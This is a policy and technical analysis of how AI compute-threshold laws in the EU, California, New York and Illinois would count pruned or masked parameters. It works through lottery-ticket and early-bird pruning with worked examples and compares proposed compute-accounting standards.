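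Counting conventions don't affect revenue. But a developer owes the heavier duties only if it exceeds both the revenue and compute thresholds, so a company can avoid them with a low operation count however much it earns. Companies that comply have a reason to object to a rival's low count, since New York and Illinois divide the cost of running the scheme among the large developers. Both states will also publish a list of the developers that have filed, so rivals can see who is absent.

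A test based on the cost of compute would treat a masked run like the equivalent dense run, because both keep the chips busy for the same amount of time. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included such a test. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, valued at average cloud prices "as reasonably assessed by the developer", according to a California State Assembly analysis. At Heim and Koessler's rough price of $70 million per 10^26 operations, the 50-trillion-token masked run costs about $105 million. If the developer declared only 3 × 10^25 operations, its cost per operation would appear to be five times that price.

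The cost of a training run can reveal that its operation count included only active parameters even though the chips also multiplied the zeros. But SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required a model to exceed both the operation threshold and the cost threshold, so a count below the operation threshold would have exempted it whatever it cost. To catch such a run by its cost, legislators would have had to make exceeding either threshold sufficient.

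### Who could settle the count

New York has the clearest power to specify how training compute is counted. The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and authorises it to adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office couldn't replace 10^26 with another number, but it could plausibly specify whether operations on zeros and mask searches count toward it. It also decides what large developers must include in their disclosure statements, and could ask for a compute estimate and the method behind it.

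In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature would have to enact them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. An active-parameter count is hard for outsiders to verify because they would need the pruning mask. A dense-equivalent count requires only the size of the unpruned network and the number of tokens, which a developer usually knows before it starts training.

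The Illinois agency may also recommend updates in annual reports that begin by January 2029. The main provisions of the engrossed bill give the agency no general power to make regulations, although it prescribes the contents of its own disclosure form. If New York adopted a counting rule, the rule wouldn't bind the other two states, but a developer would find it awkward to report a model in New York and argue that the same words exempt the model in California.

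### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

By early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year as "an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement". Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement arguing that federal regulation already overrides some state AI laws. None of these actions repeals SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, though a court could still strike down a state law.

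The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is the bill most likely to matter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would cover developers training models above 10^26 operations and bar states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let more protective state laws remain in force. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

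The revised bill could create a new dispute over whether parameters masked to zero count toward the compute threshold. Suppose Congress adopted the 10^26 threshold and a federal agency excluded masked parameters, while New York included them. New York's law would cover more models, and a court might have to decide whether a broader count makes a state law "more protective". California would come under pressure to follow the federal rule, because SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes.

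## Three proposed counting standards

An agency deciding whether masked parameters count could draw on three published proposals, none of them binding. The one closest to the European Commission, by Erben and colleagues, includes an explicit rule for sparse models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published a short list of recommendations in its 2024 *Issue Brief*. In 2025, a group of researchers published principles for AI cost and compute accounting, intended for whoever drafts an official standard.

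### The Joint Research Centre study

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to advise on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The experts also gave input on the guidelines the Commission later published. Of the study's four authors, Heim had already argued for compute thresholds in a paper with Koessler, and Sevilla had worked with Epoch AI, a research group whose data the study uses, to publish methods for estimating compute, so both have a stake in the metric working. All four recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 so that it covers roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

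By default, the authors count all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the final, deployed model. For unclear cases they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either is yes, the computation counts.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second question is needed. For each move, a search through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training the network on the resulting move took about 10^11. The search doesn't update any parameters, so using the first question alone would leave out 99.8% of the compute. The search counts under the second question because it relied on the network as it stood at that moment, and its results would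 have been much less useful to a different network.

By the same test, Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate most synthetic data, because any model can train on a text once it exists. They acknowledge that Recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission has since decided that compute used to generate private synthetic data counts.

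Distillation doesn't fit the test well. The new model (the student) often learns from the probabilities that its parent (the teacher) assigns to each possible next token, and the paper lists this among the processes that count. If the teacher is frozen (no longer learning), the paper would include the compute for running it but not for training it. But a frozen teacher gives the same probabilities for a given text regardless of the student, so a developer could store them and reuse them for another model. The answer to the second question should therefore be no. The paper's annex lists distillation as an unresolved problem.

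The amounts can be large. A student with 100 billion parameters needs 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 10 trillion tokens. Running a 500-billion-parameter teacher over the same tokens adds

2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP,

which takes the student's total to 1.6 × 10^25, above the European threshold. The teacher's own training, another 3 × 10^25, stays out.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for corporate emissions reporting, sets the same boundary. It compares distillation to recycling aluminium, where manufacturers count the energy for reprocessing the metal but not for the original smelting. That makes sense for emissions, since counting the smelting again would inflate the total across products. A compute threshold is instead meant to predict what a model can do.

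For models built from existing ones, the paper gives two rules that are hard to reconcile. If a developer merges models that it trained on different data, it adds up their compute, counting any shared base model once. If it uses existing models as the starting point for a larger one, it counts only the one that took the most compute to train. Ten models trained with 10^25 operations each would add 10^25 to the larger model's total, instead of 10^26. The paper acknowledges that a developer could hide compute this way, and suggests that regulators reconsider if anyone does.

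They also exclude discarded branches and failed experiments, on the grounds that these advance the field more than any one model. A developer might try to describe a dense search for a mask as a discarded branch, despite keeping the mask.

Finally, a developer may leave out minor activities that together make up less than 20% of total training compute. It isn't entirely clear whether these are left out of the total or only out of the detailed records, but the regulator can ask for any of them to be "explicitly counted", which suggests that they otherwise aren't counted. A dense run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could then be counted as 9.7 × 10^24, just under the threshold, if 19% of it went on minor activities. The proposal sets the limit at 20% because that slightly exceeds the usual error in compute estimates. But those errors can raise or lower the count, while a developer would use this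 allowance only to lower it.

The allowance could also cover very important work. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the main pre-training run made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the Act, and developers have since relied much more on later stages. Erben and colleagues themselves put post-training at about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, a model known for its reasoning, and say they wouldn't have expected this a year earlier.

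### An average of two different counts

Erben and colleagues want developers to estimate compute from the hardware and from the parameters, then average the two results. Across the 23 models they tested, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They use the geometric mean (the square root of the estimates' product) in the main text, but the harmonic mean (twice the product divided by the sum) in the annex.

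For a typical dense model the choice hardly matters. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is 1.18 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean 1.17 times. The masked reference run is another matter. Its hardware-based estimate is 3 × 10^25 if the developer uses the ordinary 40% utilisation, and its parameter-based estimate is 6 × 10^24 if only active parameters count:

- geometric mean: √(3 × 10^25 × 6 × 10^24) ≈ 1.34 × 10^25
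- harmonic mean: 2 × (3 × 10^25 × 6 × 10^24) ÷ (3.6 × 10^25) = 10^25

The presumption in the AI Act applies only *above* 10^25, so the run is covered under the main text and exempt under the annex. The count lands exactly on the threshold only because the example uses round numbers, but the two means also disagree for every version of this run with between 80% and about 89% of its parameters masked.

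Neither average is very informative. Averaging helps when two methods measure the same thing with some error, but here one method counts multiplications by zero and the other doesn't. The result is neither the number of operations the chips performed nor the number the sparse model needed.

The mismatch is probably an editing slip, since the annex also prints the same list of exclusions twice. The main text is inconsistent about averaging too. After comparing the two methods, the paper mainly recommends the hardware-based one for regulation, because it is simple and doesn't require a developer to reveal its model's design.

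### The rule for sparse models

The rule is to count only operations that involve active parameters. Erben and colleagues apply it to two kinds of sparsity. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so only operations in the selected experts count. Nvidia's 2:4 pattern sets two of every four neighbouring parameters to zero, so only operations on the other two count.

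In both cases the authors justify the rule by assuming that sparsity reduces computation. That is reasonable for a mixture-of-experts model, whose chips needn't process the experts that a token doesn't use, and for 2:4 sparsity on chips built to exploit it. It is wrong for a masked model run on ordinary routines, where masking saves no computation, and the authors don't discuss this case. Their wording still covers such a model because its masked parameters are zero, so the reference run comes to 6 × 10^24.

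Wu and colleagues report their results twice, counting only non-zero parameters and then counting the full dense-equivalent model. They call the lower count idealised and use the higher one because sparse training software often falls short of the ideal speed-up. At small compute budgets, very sparse models improve faster under the non-zero count, while dense models improve faster under the dense-equivalent count. Moderately sparse models do best at larger budgets under both counts.

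The instructions for 2:4 sparsity leave room for error as well. In the main text, Erben and colleagues adjust the hardware formula by substituting the chip's peak speed for sparse work. In the annex they adjust the utilisation instead. Chip makers usually quote the sparse peak as if the chip had performed the operations it skipped, which makes it twice the ordinary peak. Suppose ten thousand H100s train a 2:4 version of the reference run at 40% of a sparse peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. They need about 43 days, and the formula can give any of these totals:

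| Peak speed used | Utilisation used | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 2 × 10^15 | 40% | 3 × 10^25 |
| Ordinary, 10^15 | 40% | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Sparse, 2 × 10^15 | 20% | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Ordinary, 10^15 | 20% | 7.5 × 10^24 |

Under the rule, the correct count is 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which covers only the non-zero half. A developer who follows the main text and uses the advertised sparse speed gets the dense-equivalent count of 3 × 10^25. Using the ordinary speed and also halving the utilisation gives 7.5 × 10^24, which is half the correct count and below the European threshold of 10^25.

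The annex also has a formula for frozen parameters, which counts four operations per token for each one instead of six because training doesn't update them. A masked parameter, which stays at zero throughout training, is arguably frozen too. With 100 billion parameters at six operations and 400 billion at four, the masked reference run comes to 2.2 × 10^25 operations. The specific rule for sparse models presumably takes priority, but the two rules are in the same paragraph and put the same run on opposite sides of the threshold.

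For models with 1-bit parameters, Erben and colleagues instead recommend calculating "actual operations performed rather than theoretical full-precision equivalents". Applying that principle to the masked run would give 3 × 10^25 operations, because the chips did perform the multiplications by zero.

Their figure for 1-bit models such as BitNet, which replaces multiplications with operations that use much less energy, doesn't follow the principle either. Using published energy figures for a 30-billion-parameter model, they found that BitNet's arithmetic used 38.3 times less energy than the 16-bit equivalent. They then divided the usual six operations per parameter per token by 38.3 to get 0.16, which would reduce the reference run's count from 3 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^23.

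But using less energy for an operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. Even if BitNet eliminated every multiplication and kept every addition, the coefficient would only fall from six to three, and the reference run would come to 1.5 × 10^25. The study's main text uses 0.16 for training, but a footnote describes it as an estimate for inference, which means running a finished model. The annex also counts all operations equally whatever their precision, which rules out a lower weight for low-precision ones. A regulator could drop the 0.16 coefficient and still use the rest of the study.

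### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The Frontier Model Forum represents companies that would have to report under these thresholds, and several of its recommendations would lower these companies' compute counts or the number of reports they file. Developers would not count recomputed results or discarded branches. If several variants of one foundation model exceeded a threshold, developers would report only the best one in a given period, such as six months. However, the Commission also exempts recomputation, and Erben and colleagues say their analysis agrees with many of the forum's practices.

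Other forum recommendations would raise the count. The forum's hardware-based method multiplies chip-days by peak speed without correcting for utilisation. For the dense reference run at 40% utilisation, this gives 7.5 × 10^25 operations, 2.5 times the real total. The forum suggests the method for a first assessment, where an upper limit is useful, and considers a formula based on the model's architecture more precise. The forum is also stricter than the Joint Research Centre study on combined models. If a developer joins separately trained models and trains the result further, the forum counts all the computation. The ten models of 10^25 operations each would then contribute 10^26.

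The brief has no rule on operations involving zeros. It mentions sparse models only once, to let developers ignore the small network that chooses the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. As with the Commission's annex, a developer of a masked model could cite the exclusion of recomputed results to argue against counting operations on zeros, but the instruction to treat all operations equally supports counting them.

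The forum allows only approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Leaving out operations on zeros would reduce the masked reference run's total by 80%, so its developer couldn't call the omission an approximation. The developer would have to argue that these operations were never part of training compute.

The forum's rule excludes more earlier runs than its reasoning supports. The forum excludes discarded branches because their information "is not explicitly included in the final model". If an earlier run finds a mask that the final model uses, the final model includes information from that run, so this reason for excluding it wouldn't apply.

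The brief doesn't discuss distillation. The forum treats models as separate if a developer never trained them together, so a student model's count would probably not include its teacher's training.

### Principles aimed at gaming

The 2025 accounting principles come from researchers who knew of no openly available guidelines other than the forum's. These researchers agree with the forum in part, but point out that it represents industry interests. Their seven principles aim to reduce opportunities for gaming, avoid discouraging developers from making their models safer, and let different companies and jurisdictions apply a standard consistently.

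Preventing gaming is the aim most relevant to masked training. An active-parameter rule lowers the reported compute even when the masks save no computation, so someone drafting a standard to prevent gaming would want to count the masked parameters too, or at least require evidence that the software skipped them.

Consistency is harder to achieve because the executed count depends on each company's software. A dense-equivalent count doesn't depend on software, but it includes arithmetic that the company avoided.

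The aim of not discouraging safety work may conflict with the advice in the Joint Research Centre study. If safety training adds to the count, a developer close to a threshold has a reason to do less of it. An exemption would remove that reason, but Erben and colleagues advise against one, arguing that safety training can improve capabilities and is often hard to distinguish from training that does. I find their argument persuasive, especially because the developer would decide which of its training counted as safety work.

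### Nothing official in 2026

No standards body appears to have issued a method for counting training compute in 2026. The closest document is TS 42112, a technical specification on training efficiency that the International Organization for Standardization published in June (ISO, 2026). It helps developers compare and improve training methods, but its stated scope doesn't include counting operations for legal thresholds. In September, *Beyond Training* still cited a study, apparently the Joint Research Centre's, as the most technically detailed defence of compute thresholds.

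Developers have started to apply the Commission's formulas anyway, but their totals still depend heavily on the utilisation figures they choose. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on two language models, reports that training the larger one took 4.6 × 10^23 operations over about 88,000 chip-hours. This total uses separate utilisation figures for each stage of training, measured on the smaller model, with one as high as 85%. Assuming 30% utilisation throughout would have given about 2.1 × 10^23 operations, and the forum's method, which doesn't correct for utilisation, would have given 7.1 × 10^23.

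All three totals are far below the 10^25 threshold, so the choice of standard did not affect the outcome in this case. But the highest total is more than three times the lowest, even before considering how to count operations on zeros.

The Joint Research Centre study and the forum's brief answer many of the same practical questions, and the table compares their answers:

| Question | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Agreement or conflict |
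|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | All operations equal, but a discount for 1-bit models | All operations equal | Agree, except on 1-bit models |
| Operations on zeros | Leave out | No rule | Open: 6 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25 for the masked reference run |
| Discarded branches | Leave out | Leave out | Agree, though the forum's reason wouldn't cover a mask that a developer reuses |
| Recomputed results | No specific rule | Leave out | Open |
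| Running a frozen teacher | Count | No rule | Open |
| Training a frozen teacher | Leave out | No rule, but probably leave out | Probably agree |
| Existing models combined and trained further | Count the most expensive | Count all | Conflict: a factor of ten for ten equal models |
| Hardware formula | Corrects for utilisation | Uses peak speed alone | Conflict: a factor of 2.5 for the dense reference run |
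| Choice of method | Average both, or prefer hardware | Either, with the architecture formula often better | Conflict |
| Permitted omissions | Less than 20% | Less than 5% | Conflict |

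## Iterative pruning: a dense search followed by a sparse run

Neither the Joint Research Centre study nor the forum's brief has a rule for a developer who discards a run's trained weights but keeps its mask. This happens repeatedly in iterative pruning. The developer trains the full network to find out which parameters matter, discards the trained weights and starts again with fewer parameters. The examples so far assumed one dense search run, but the best-known method often needs ten or more training runs to find its mask.

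### How the search works

Researchers have long been able to remove over 90% of a trained network's parameters with little loss of accuracy. Training such a small network from the start would save a lot of compute, but the result was usually less accurate. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that the parameters' starting values were the cause. They hypothesized that a dense network with random starting values already contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from those same values, can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

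The search for one goes as follows:

1. Give every parameter a random starting value, save these values, and train the full network to the end.
2. Remove the 20% of parameters whose trained values are closest to zero.
3. Reset the surviving parameters to their saved starting values.
4. Train the survivors, remove another 20% of them, reset the rest, and repeat until the network is sparse enough.
5. Train the last set of survivors to produce the final model.

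In the toy layer, the two surviving parameters had trained values of 6 and −4. If they started at 0.4 and −0.3, the reset returns them to those starting values, and the other eight parameters stay at zero. The choice of which two parameters to keep is all that remains from the earlier training.

If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining parameters, the density after i rounds is (1 − p)^i. Ten rounds at 20% leave 0.8^10, or 10.7%, of the parameters. A developer can also do all the pruning in one step after a single dense run. Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets this way, but they found smaller ones by pruning repeatedly.

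### What researchers have tested, and at what scale

Frankle and Carbin's networks had between 266,000 and 20 million parameters and classified handwritten digits or small photographs. On the smallest network, tickets with 21% of the parameters reached their lowest error on held-out data in 38% fewer steps than the full network. With further pruning, the tickets' accuracy stayed above the full network's until only 3.6% of the parameters remained, when it fell to the same level.

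They also tested whether the mask alone explained these results, by keeping it and drawing new random starting values. At 21% density, the network with its original values learned 2.5 times faster than the one with new values and was half a percentage point more accurate. They didn't try larger datasets, because the search meant training a network 15 or more times in a row.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found that resetting the parameters to their initial values no longer worked on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their pruned version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 73.7%, which was 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.1% they got with a random mask. When they reset the parameters to their values from about 5.5% of the way through training, the pruned network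 matched the full one. For three other networks, the earliest point that worked was between about 0.8% and 3.5% of the way through.

Their explanation is that early training is unstable. Two copies of a network that see the same data in a different order can reach such different solutions that averaging their weights gives a useless network. Copies made after this early phase reach solutions in the same region. A mask from one run is probably of little use to another run that reaches a very different solution. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Maene, Li and Moens, 2021) later showed that large networks can be reset all the way to their starting values if the training method is stable enough.

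For language models, the main early evidence comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020). Chen, Frankle and colleagues used a 110-million-parameter version of BERT, an early language model, and started from its pre-trained weights rather than random values. They trained it on one task, removed 10% of the remaining parameters, reset the rest to their pre-trained values, and repeated the process.

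They found tickets that roughly matched the full model on all eleven tasks, at sparsities from 40% to 90%. On one sentence-pair comparison task, a ticket at 70% sparsity scored 82.6%, against 82.4% for full BERT. A random mask scored 67.5%, and the ticket's mask with random starting weights scored 61.0%. The 90% figure comes from only two tasks, and on one of them a random mask scored 53.5%, close to full BERT's 54.9%. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), a parallel study, also found that BERT performed almost as well when pruned before fine-tuning.

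Later work has extended the method to other Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), researchers did so by resetting the weights to the values they had after several training steps. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a pre-trained language model needs no search, because a large enough random selection of parameters works. That doesn't help a developer who needs a mask for pre-training, which usually uses most of the compute.

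No published experiment appears to have used iterative pruning to pre-train a language model near the legal compute thresholds. The reference run's model is about 4,500 times the size of the BERT that Chen and colleagues pruned. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists efficiency and scalability as open problems. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) argues that so much retraining defeats the original purpose of making training more efficient.

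### Counting eleven runs

Suppose that the method did work for the reference run. The developer prunes 20% per round for ten rounds, resets to the original starting values each time, and trains on all 10 trillion tokens in every run. That makes ten search runs and one final run. If only surviving parameters count, the total is

3 × 10^25 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + … + 0.8^10) ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the chips still multiply by the zeroed weights, every run uses as much compute as the first, and the 11 runs total 11 × 3 × 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^26, operations.

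| Run | Density | This run, active-parameter | All runs so far, active-parameter | All runs so far, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.4 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 51.2% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 41.0% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 8 | 21.0% | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
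| 11 | 10.7% | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 |

Counting only active parameters, the final run alone comes to 3.2 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold. With the search included, the model exceeds both the European and American thresholds, whether or not zeroed parameters are counted. The highest total for the same finished model is about a hundred times the lowest.

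Each extra round adds 3 × 10^25 to the executed count. The active-parameter count grows by only 80% as much each round as in the round before, so it can never exceed 1.5 × 10^26, or five times the dense run. Removing 10% per round, as Chen and colleagues did, would raise that limit to ten times the dense run.

A developer would be unlikely to do all this just to avoid reporting. On ten thousand H100s with ordinary routines, eleven runs of 87 days take more than two and a half years. At Heim and Koessler's rough prices, they cost about $230 million, against $21 million for the dense run alone. Frankle and colleagues pruned their ImageNet networks in one step to save compute. For the reference run, a one-step search would bring the total to 3.3 × 10^25 operations if only active parameters are counted, or 6 × 10^25 if all executed operations are. Methods that find the mask early in a single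 run use even less compute. If the search's compute counts, even a one-step search puts the model above the European threshold, while the final run alone can fall below it.

### Whether the search is training

The argument for leaving out the search's compute is that the developer undoes every weight update made during the search, so the finished sparse model contains no parameter value learned in it. Similarly, when a developer trains a model that turns out badly and deletes it, nobody adds that compute to the next model. Chen and colleagues note that researchers could have trained the smaller network from the start if they had known which one to choose. A developer who guessed the mask would get the same model with 3.2 × 10^24 operations.

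In practice, though, a developer can't guess the mask. Maene and colleagues conclude that researchers could not have found the existing tickets without dense training first. Without the search there would be no mask and no final model, whereas a developer could leave out a failed experiment and still get the same final model. The mask may also contain information learned from the data. Frankle and Carbin, who used the training data heavily to find their tickets, suspect that a ticket's structure is adapted to the task.

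I find the argument for inclusion stronger, although the full total overstates what the search achieved. A winning ticket, by definition, performs about as well as the original dense network, which took 3 × 10^25 operations to train once. As a measure of the model's likely capability, the final run's 3.2 × 10^24 is therefore too low by a factor of about nine, and the whole-pipeline count of 1.4 × 10^26 is too high by a factor of more than four. A regulator who wants the count to predict capability would find the first dense run's total more useful than either.

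#### The Commission's clauses

The European Commission's general rule favours counting the compute used in a single dense search, and the exemption for lessons learnt by humans fits poorly. Both points still hold when the search is repeated. A developer might have a better case under the exemption for auxiliary models, by describing the dense network as a separate model used only to select parameters. But the dense network isn't really separate, since the final model consists of some of its parameters, reset to their starting values.

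*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, offers some support for counting the dense search. According to the summary, the guidelines add the original model's compute to the total for a distilled variant, or for a quantised one, which stores its parameters at lower precision. A pruned network is arguably a similar variant. But the annex doesn't require developers to count the training of a distilled model's parent, so the summary isn't a reliable guide.

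How much compute the clause on existing weights covers depends on which weights the final run starts from. If it starts from weights saved 5% of the way through the dense run, the clause covers the 1.5 × 10^24 operations that produced them, but doesn't clearly cover the other 95% of the dense run. If it starts from a finished pre-trained model, as it did with BERT, the clause covers all of the pre-training.

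There is also a variant of the method that never resets the weights. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes it as restarting only the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large each parameter adjustment is. The survivors keep their trained values from one round to the next, so the final model's weights carry the updates from all eleven runs. The table compares the three versions, counting only operations on surviving parameters:

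| Final run starts from | Clearly counts | Open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Original random values | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.34 × 10^26 |
| Values from 5% into the dense run | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1.27 × 10^26 |
| Trained values from the previous round | 1.4 × 10^26 | None |

All three versions involve nearly the same amount of arithmetic. If disputed compute doesn't count, a developer can keep its total below 10^25 by throwing away the trained weights after each round.

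#### The Joint Research Centre's two questions

Erben and colleagues first ask whether the computation directly updates the final model's parameters. If the developer resets the parameters to their original values, the dense run does not, because none of its updates survive. If the developer resets them to an early checkpoint, only the first 5% of the dense run does.

Erben and colleagues' second question is whether the computation creates model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state. The mask is certainly model-specific, since both Frankle and Carbin's tickets and the BERT tickets did worse with new starting values. It is less clearly an input, because the examples Erben and colleagues give are training signals such as data, labels and a teacher's probabilities. A mask is none of these, although it determines which parameters each forward pass uses and which ones change.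 It also reflects the network's state at the end of the previous run, which the developer erases before the next run begins.

The closest precedent in Erben and colleagues' study is Tülu 405B, a language model whose developers trained it to prefer useful answers to less useful ones. This training required the probabilities that an earlier, frozen copy of the model assigned to each answer. Erben and colleagues count the compute for producing these probabilities, even though the developers could produce them in advance and store them, because they are useless for training another model. For the same reason, it seems that the compute for finding a mask that works only with one set of starting values should be counted.

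But they count only the forward passes that produced the probabilities. The equivalent step for a mask is ranking the trained parameters by size, which takes almost no compute. The precedent leaves open whether training those parameters counts as part of creating the mask.

The annex to their study adds three grounds for exclusion, which give mixed results for a search that resets to the original values:

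- The computation doesn't directly update the final model's parameters. This holds for the search.
- Its outputs never feed into the calculations that update the final model. This doesn't hold, at least if the mask is an input, because every update in the final run uses it.
- The developer could do it at any point without affecting the outcome. This doesn't hold either, because the search has to finish before the final run begins.

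The search is excluded if one ground is enough but counts if all three must apply, and Erben and colleagues don't specify which rule applies.

For discarded branches, they advise including "only the compute spent on the final training run". Read literally, this excludes all ten search runs. But the reason they give, that experiments contribute to the field in general, hardly applies to a mask made for one network. The developer also couldn't use the 20% allowance they give for minor activities, since the search makes up 98% of the active-parameter total.

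### A mask used for several models

Chen and colleagues justify the compute used in a search by reusing the result. They ran one search on BERT's pre-training task, filling in missing words, and found a mask at 70% sparsity. On every other task, it performed at least as well as a mask of the same sparsity found on that task. Frankle and colleagues likewise point out that reusing masks spreads the compute used to find them across multiple uses.

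Suppose the developer of the reference run uses the mask to train 20 different models. One way to count would be to divide the search compute equally among them. Each model would then count for 6.7 × 10^24 from the search plus 3.2 × 10^24 from its own final run, a total of 9.9 × 10^24, which is just below the European threshold. With 19 models, each would be just above it. A developer could therefore bring its main model under the threshold by training a few extra models.

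Counting the full search toward every model's total avoids this, and it matches how the Commission treats existing weights. If a developer builds several models from one base model, the base model's training counts in full toward each one. The search then appears in 20 totals, but this isn't harmful double counting, because the threshold applies to each model separately.

Reuse also affects the Joint Research Centre's second question, because Erben and colleagues don't count outputs that developers can easily reuse to train other models. The BERT mask works for many tasks, but only with the same pre-trained weights. Other masks work with new weights. Frankle and Carbin confirmed an earlier finding that VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million parameters, can lose up to 80% of them and still match its original accuracy when trained from new random values. Beyond 80%, the starting values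 mattered. A moderately sparse mask may therefore be a reusable design, while a very sparse one is tied to a particular network. The developer of the reference run would need to repeat the final run with new starting values to show which kind of mask it had.

The Commission doesn't require developers to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. If it treated masks the same way, a developer could cut its total from 1.4 × 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^24 by publishing its mask. The exemption would make more sense for another company that downloads the mask, since that company may have no way of knowing how much compute the search took. The mask's creator could have reached 10.7% density by training the network once, using 3 × 10^25 operations, or ten times.

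## Training that is sparse from the start or pruned early

Iterative pruning uses nearly all of its compute to find the mask. Methods that need less compute find the mask early in a single run, choose it before training starts, or keep changing it during training. If only active parameters count, a run using one of these methods can stay below the European threshold, and there is no earlier compute-intensive search for a regulator to add to the total.

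### Early-bird tickets

*Drawing early-bird tickets* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that the parts of a network that matter can often be identified long before training ends. The researchers trained two image classifiers on sets of small photographs for 160 epochs (passes through the data) and pruned copies of the classifiers at different points. Subnetworks drawn as early as the 20th epoch could be retrained to about the same accuracy as those drawn at the end, and some were more accurate.

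Their method prunes channels, which are whole groups of parameters that each detect one feature of an image. It decides when to prune as follows:

1. After each epoch, work out which channels pruning would remove at that point, and record the answer as a mask.
2. Count the entries that differ from the previous epoch's mask, and scale the count to between 0 and 1. This is the mask distance.
3. Once the last five distances are all below 0.1, stop training the full network and prune it.
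4. Retrain the remaining network, starting from the weights it already has.

In a layer with ten channels, swapping one kept channel for another changes two of the ten entries. That is a distance of 0.2, so dense training would continue. The test takes little compute, adding less than 0.03% to the operations for one of the classifiers.

Removing whole channels leaves a smaller dense network, which ordinary chips can run without multiplying by any zeros. This saves both arithmetic and energy, though proportionally less energy. For a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet with 70% of its channels pruned, You et al. calculated that training took 31% of the operations needed for the unpruned network. On a small Nvidia board, they measured the energy used for training at 43% of the unpruned network's. Accuracy fell from about 76% to 70%.

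Their headline saving is much larger, 5.8 to 10.7 times less energy, but that is relative to other pruning methods rather than ordinary dense training. It also comes from a version that trains in 8-bit numbers, whose energy use they estimated rather than measured. In one test, switching to 8-bit numbers cut energy use by a factor of five but left the number of operations almost unchanged.

There is less evidence for language models. *Early Transformers* (2024) looked for early-bird tickets in language models only during fine-tuning. *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) applies the idea to image generators. *When to Prune?*, by researchers at Nvidia, uses a similar test, in which the developer ranks neurons by importance and prunes once the structure of the subnetwork formed by the top-ranked neurons stops changing.

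### The reference run, pruned after a tenth of its tokens

When the number of active parameters changes during training, the developer has to count each stage separately:

C ≈ 6 × the sum, over all stages, of (active parameters × tokens in that stage).

Suppose the developer of the reference run trains all 500 billion parameters on the first trillion tokens, prunes to 20% density, and trains the remaining 100 billion on the other nine trillion. The active-parameter count is

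6 × (5 × 10^11 × 10^12 + 10^11 × 9 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is 28% of the dense total and below the European threshold. If the developer masks individual parameters and uses ordinary routines, the chips still execute 3 × 10^25 operations. If it removes whole channels, as You and colleagues did, the chips execute about 8.4 × 10^24, with no operations on zeros whose inclusion could be disputed. Either way, the total includes the dense stage that produced the mask.

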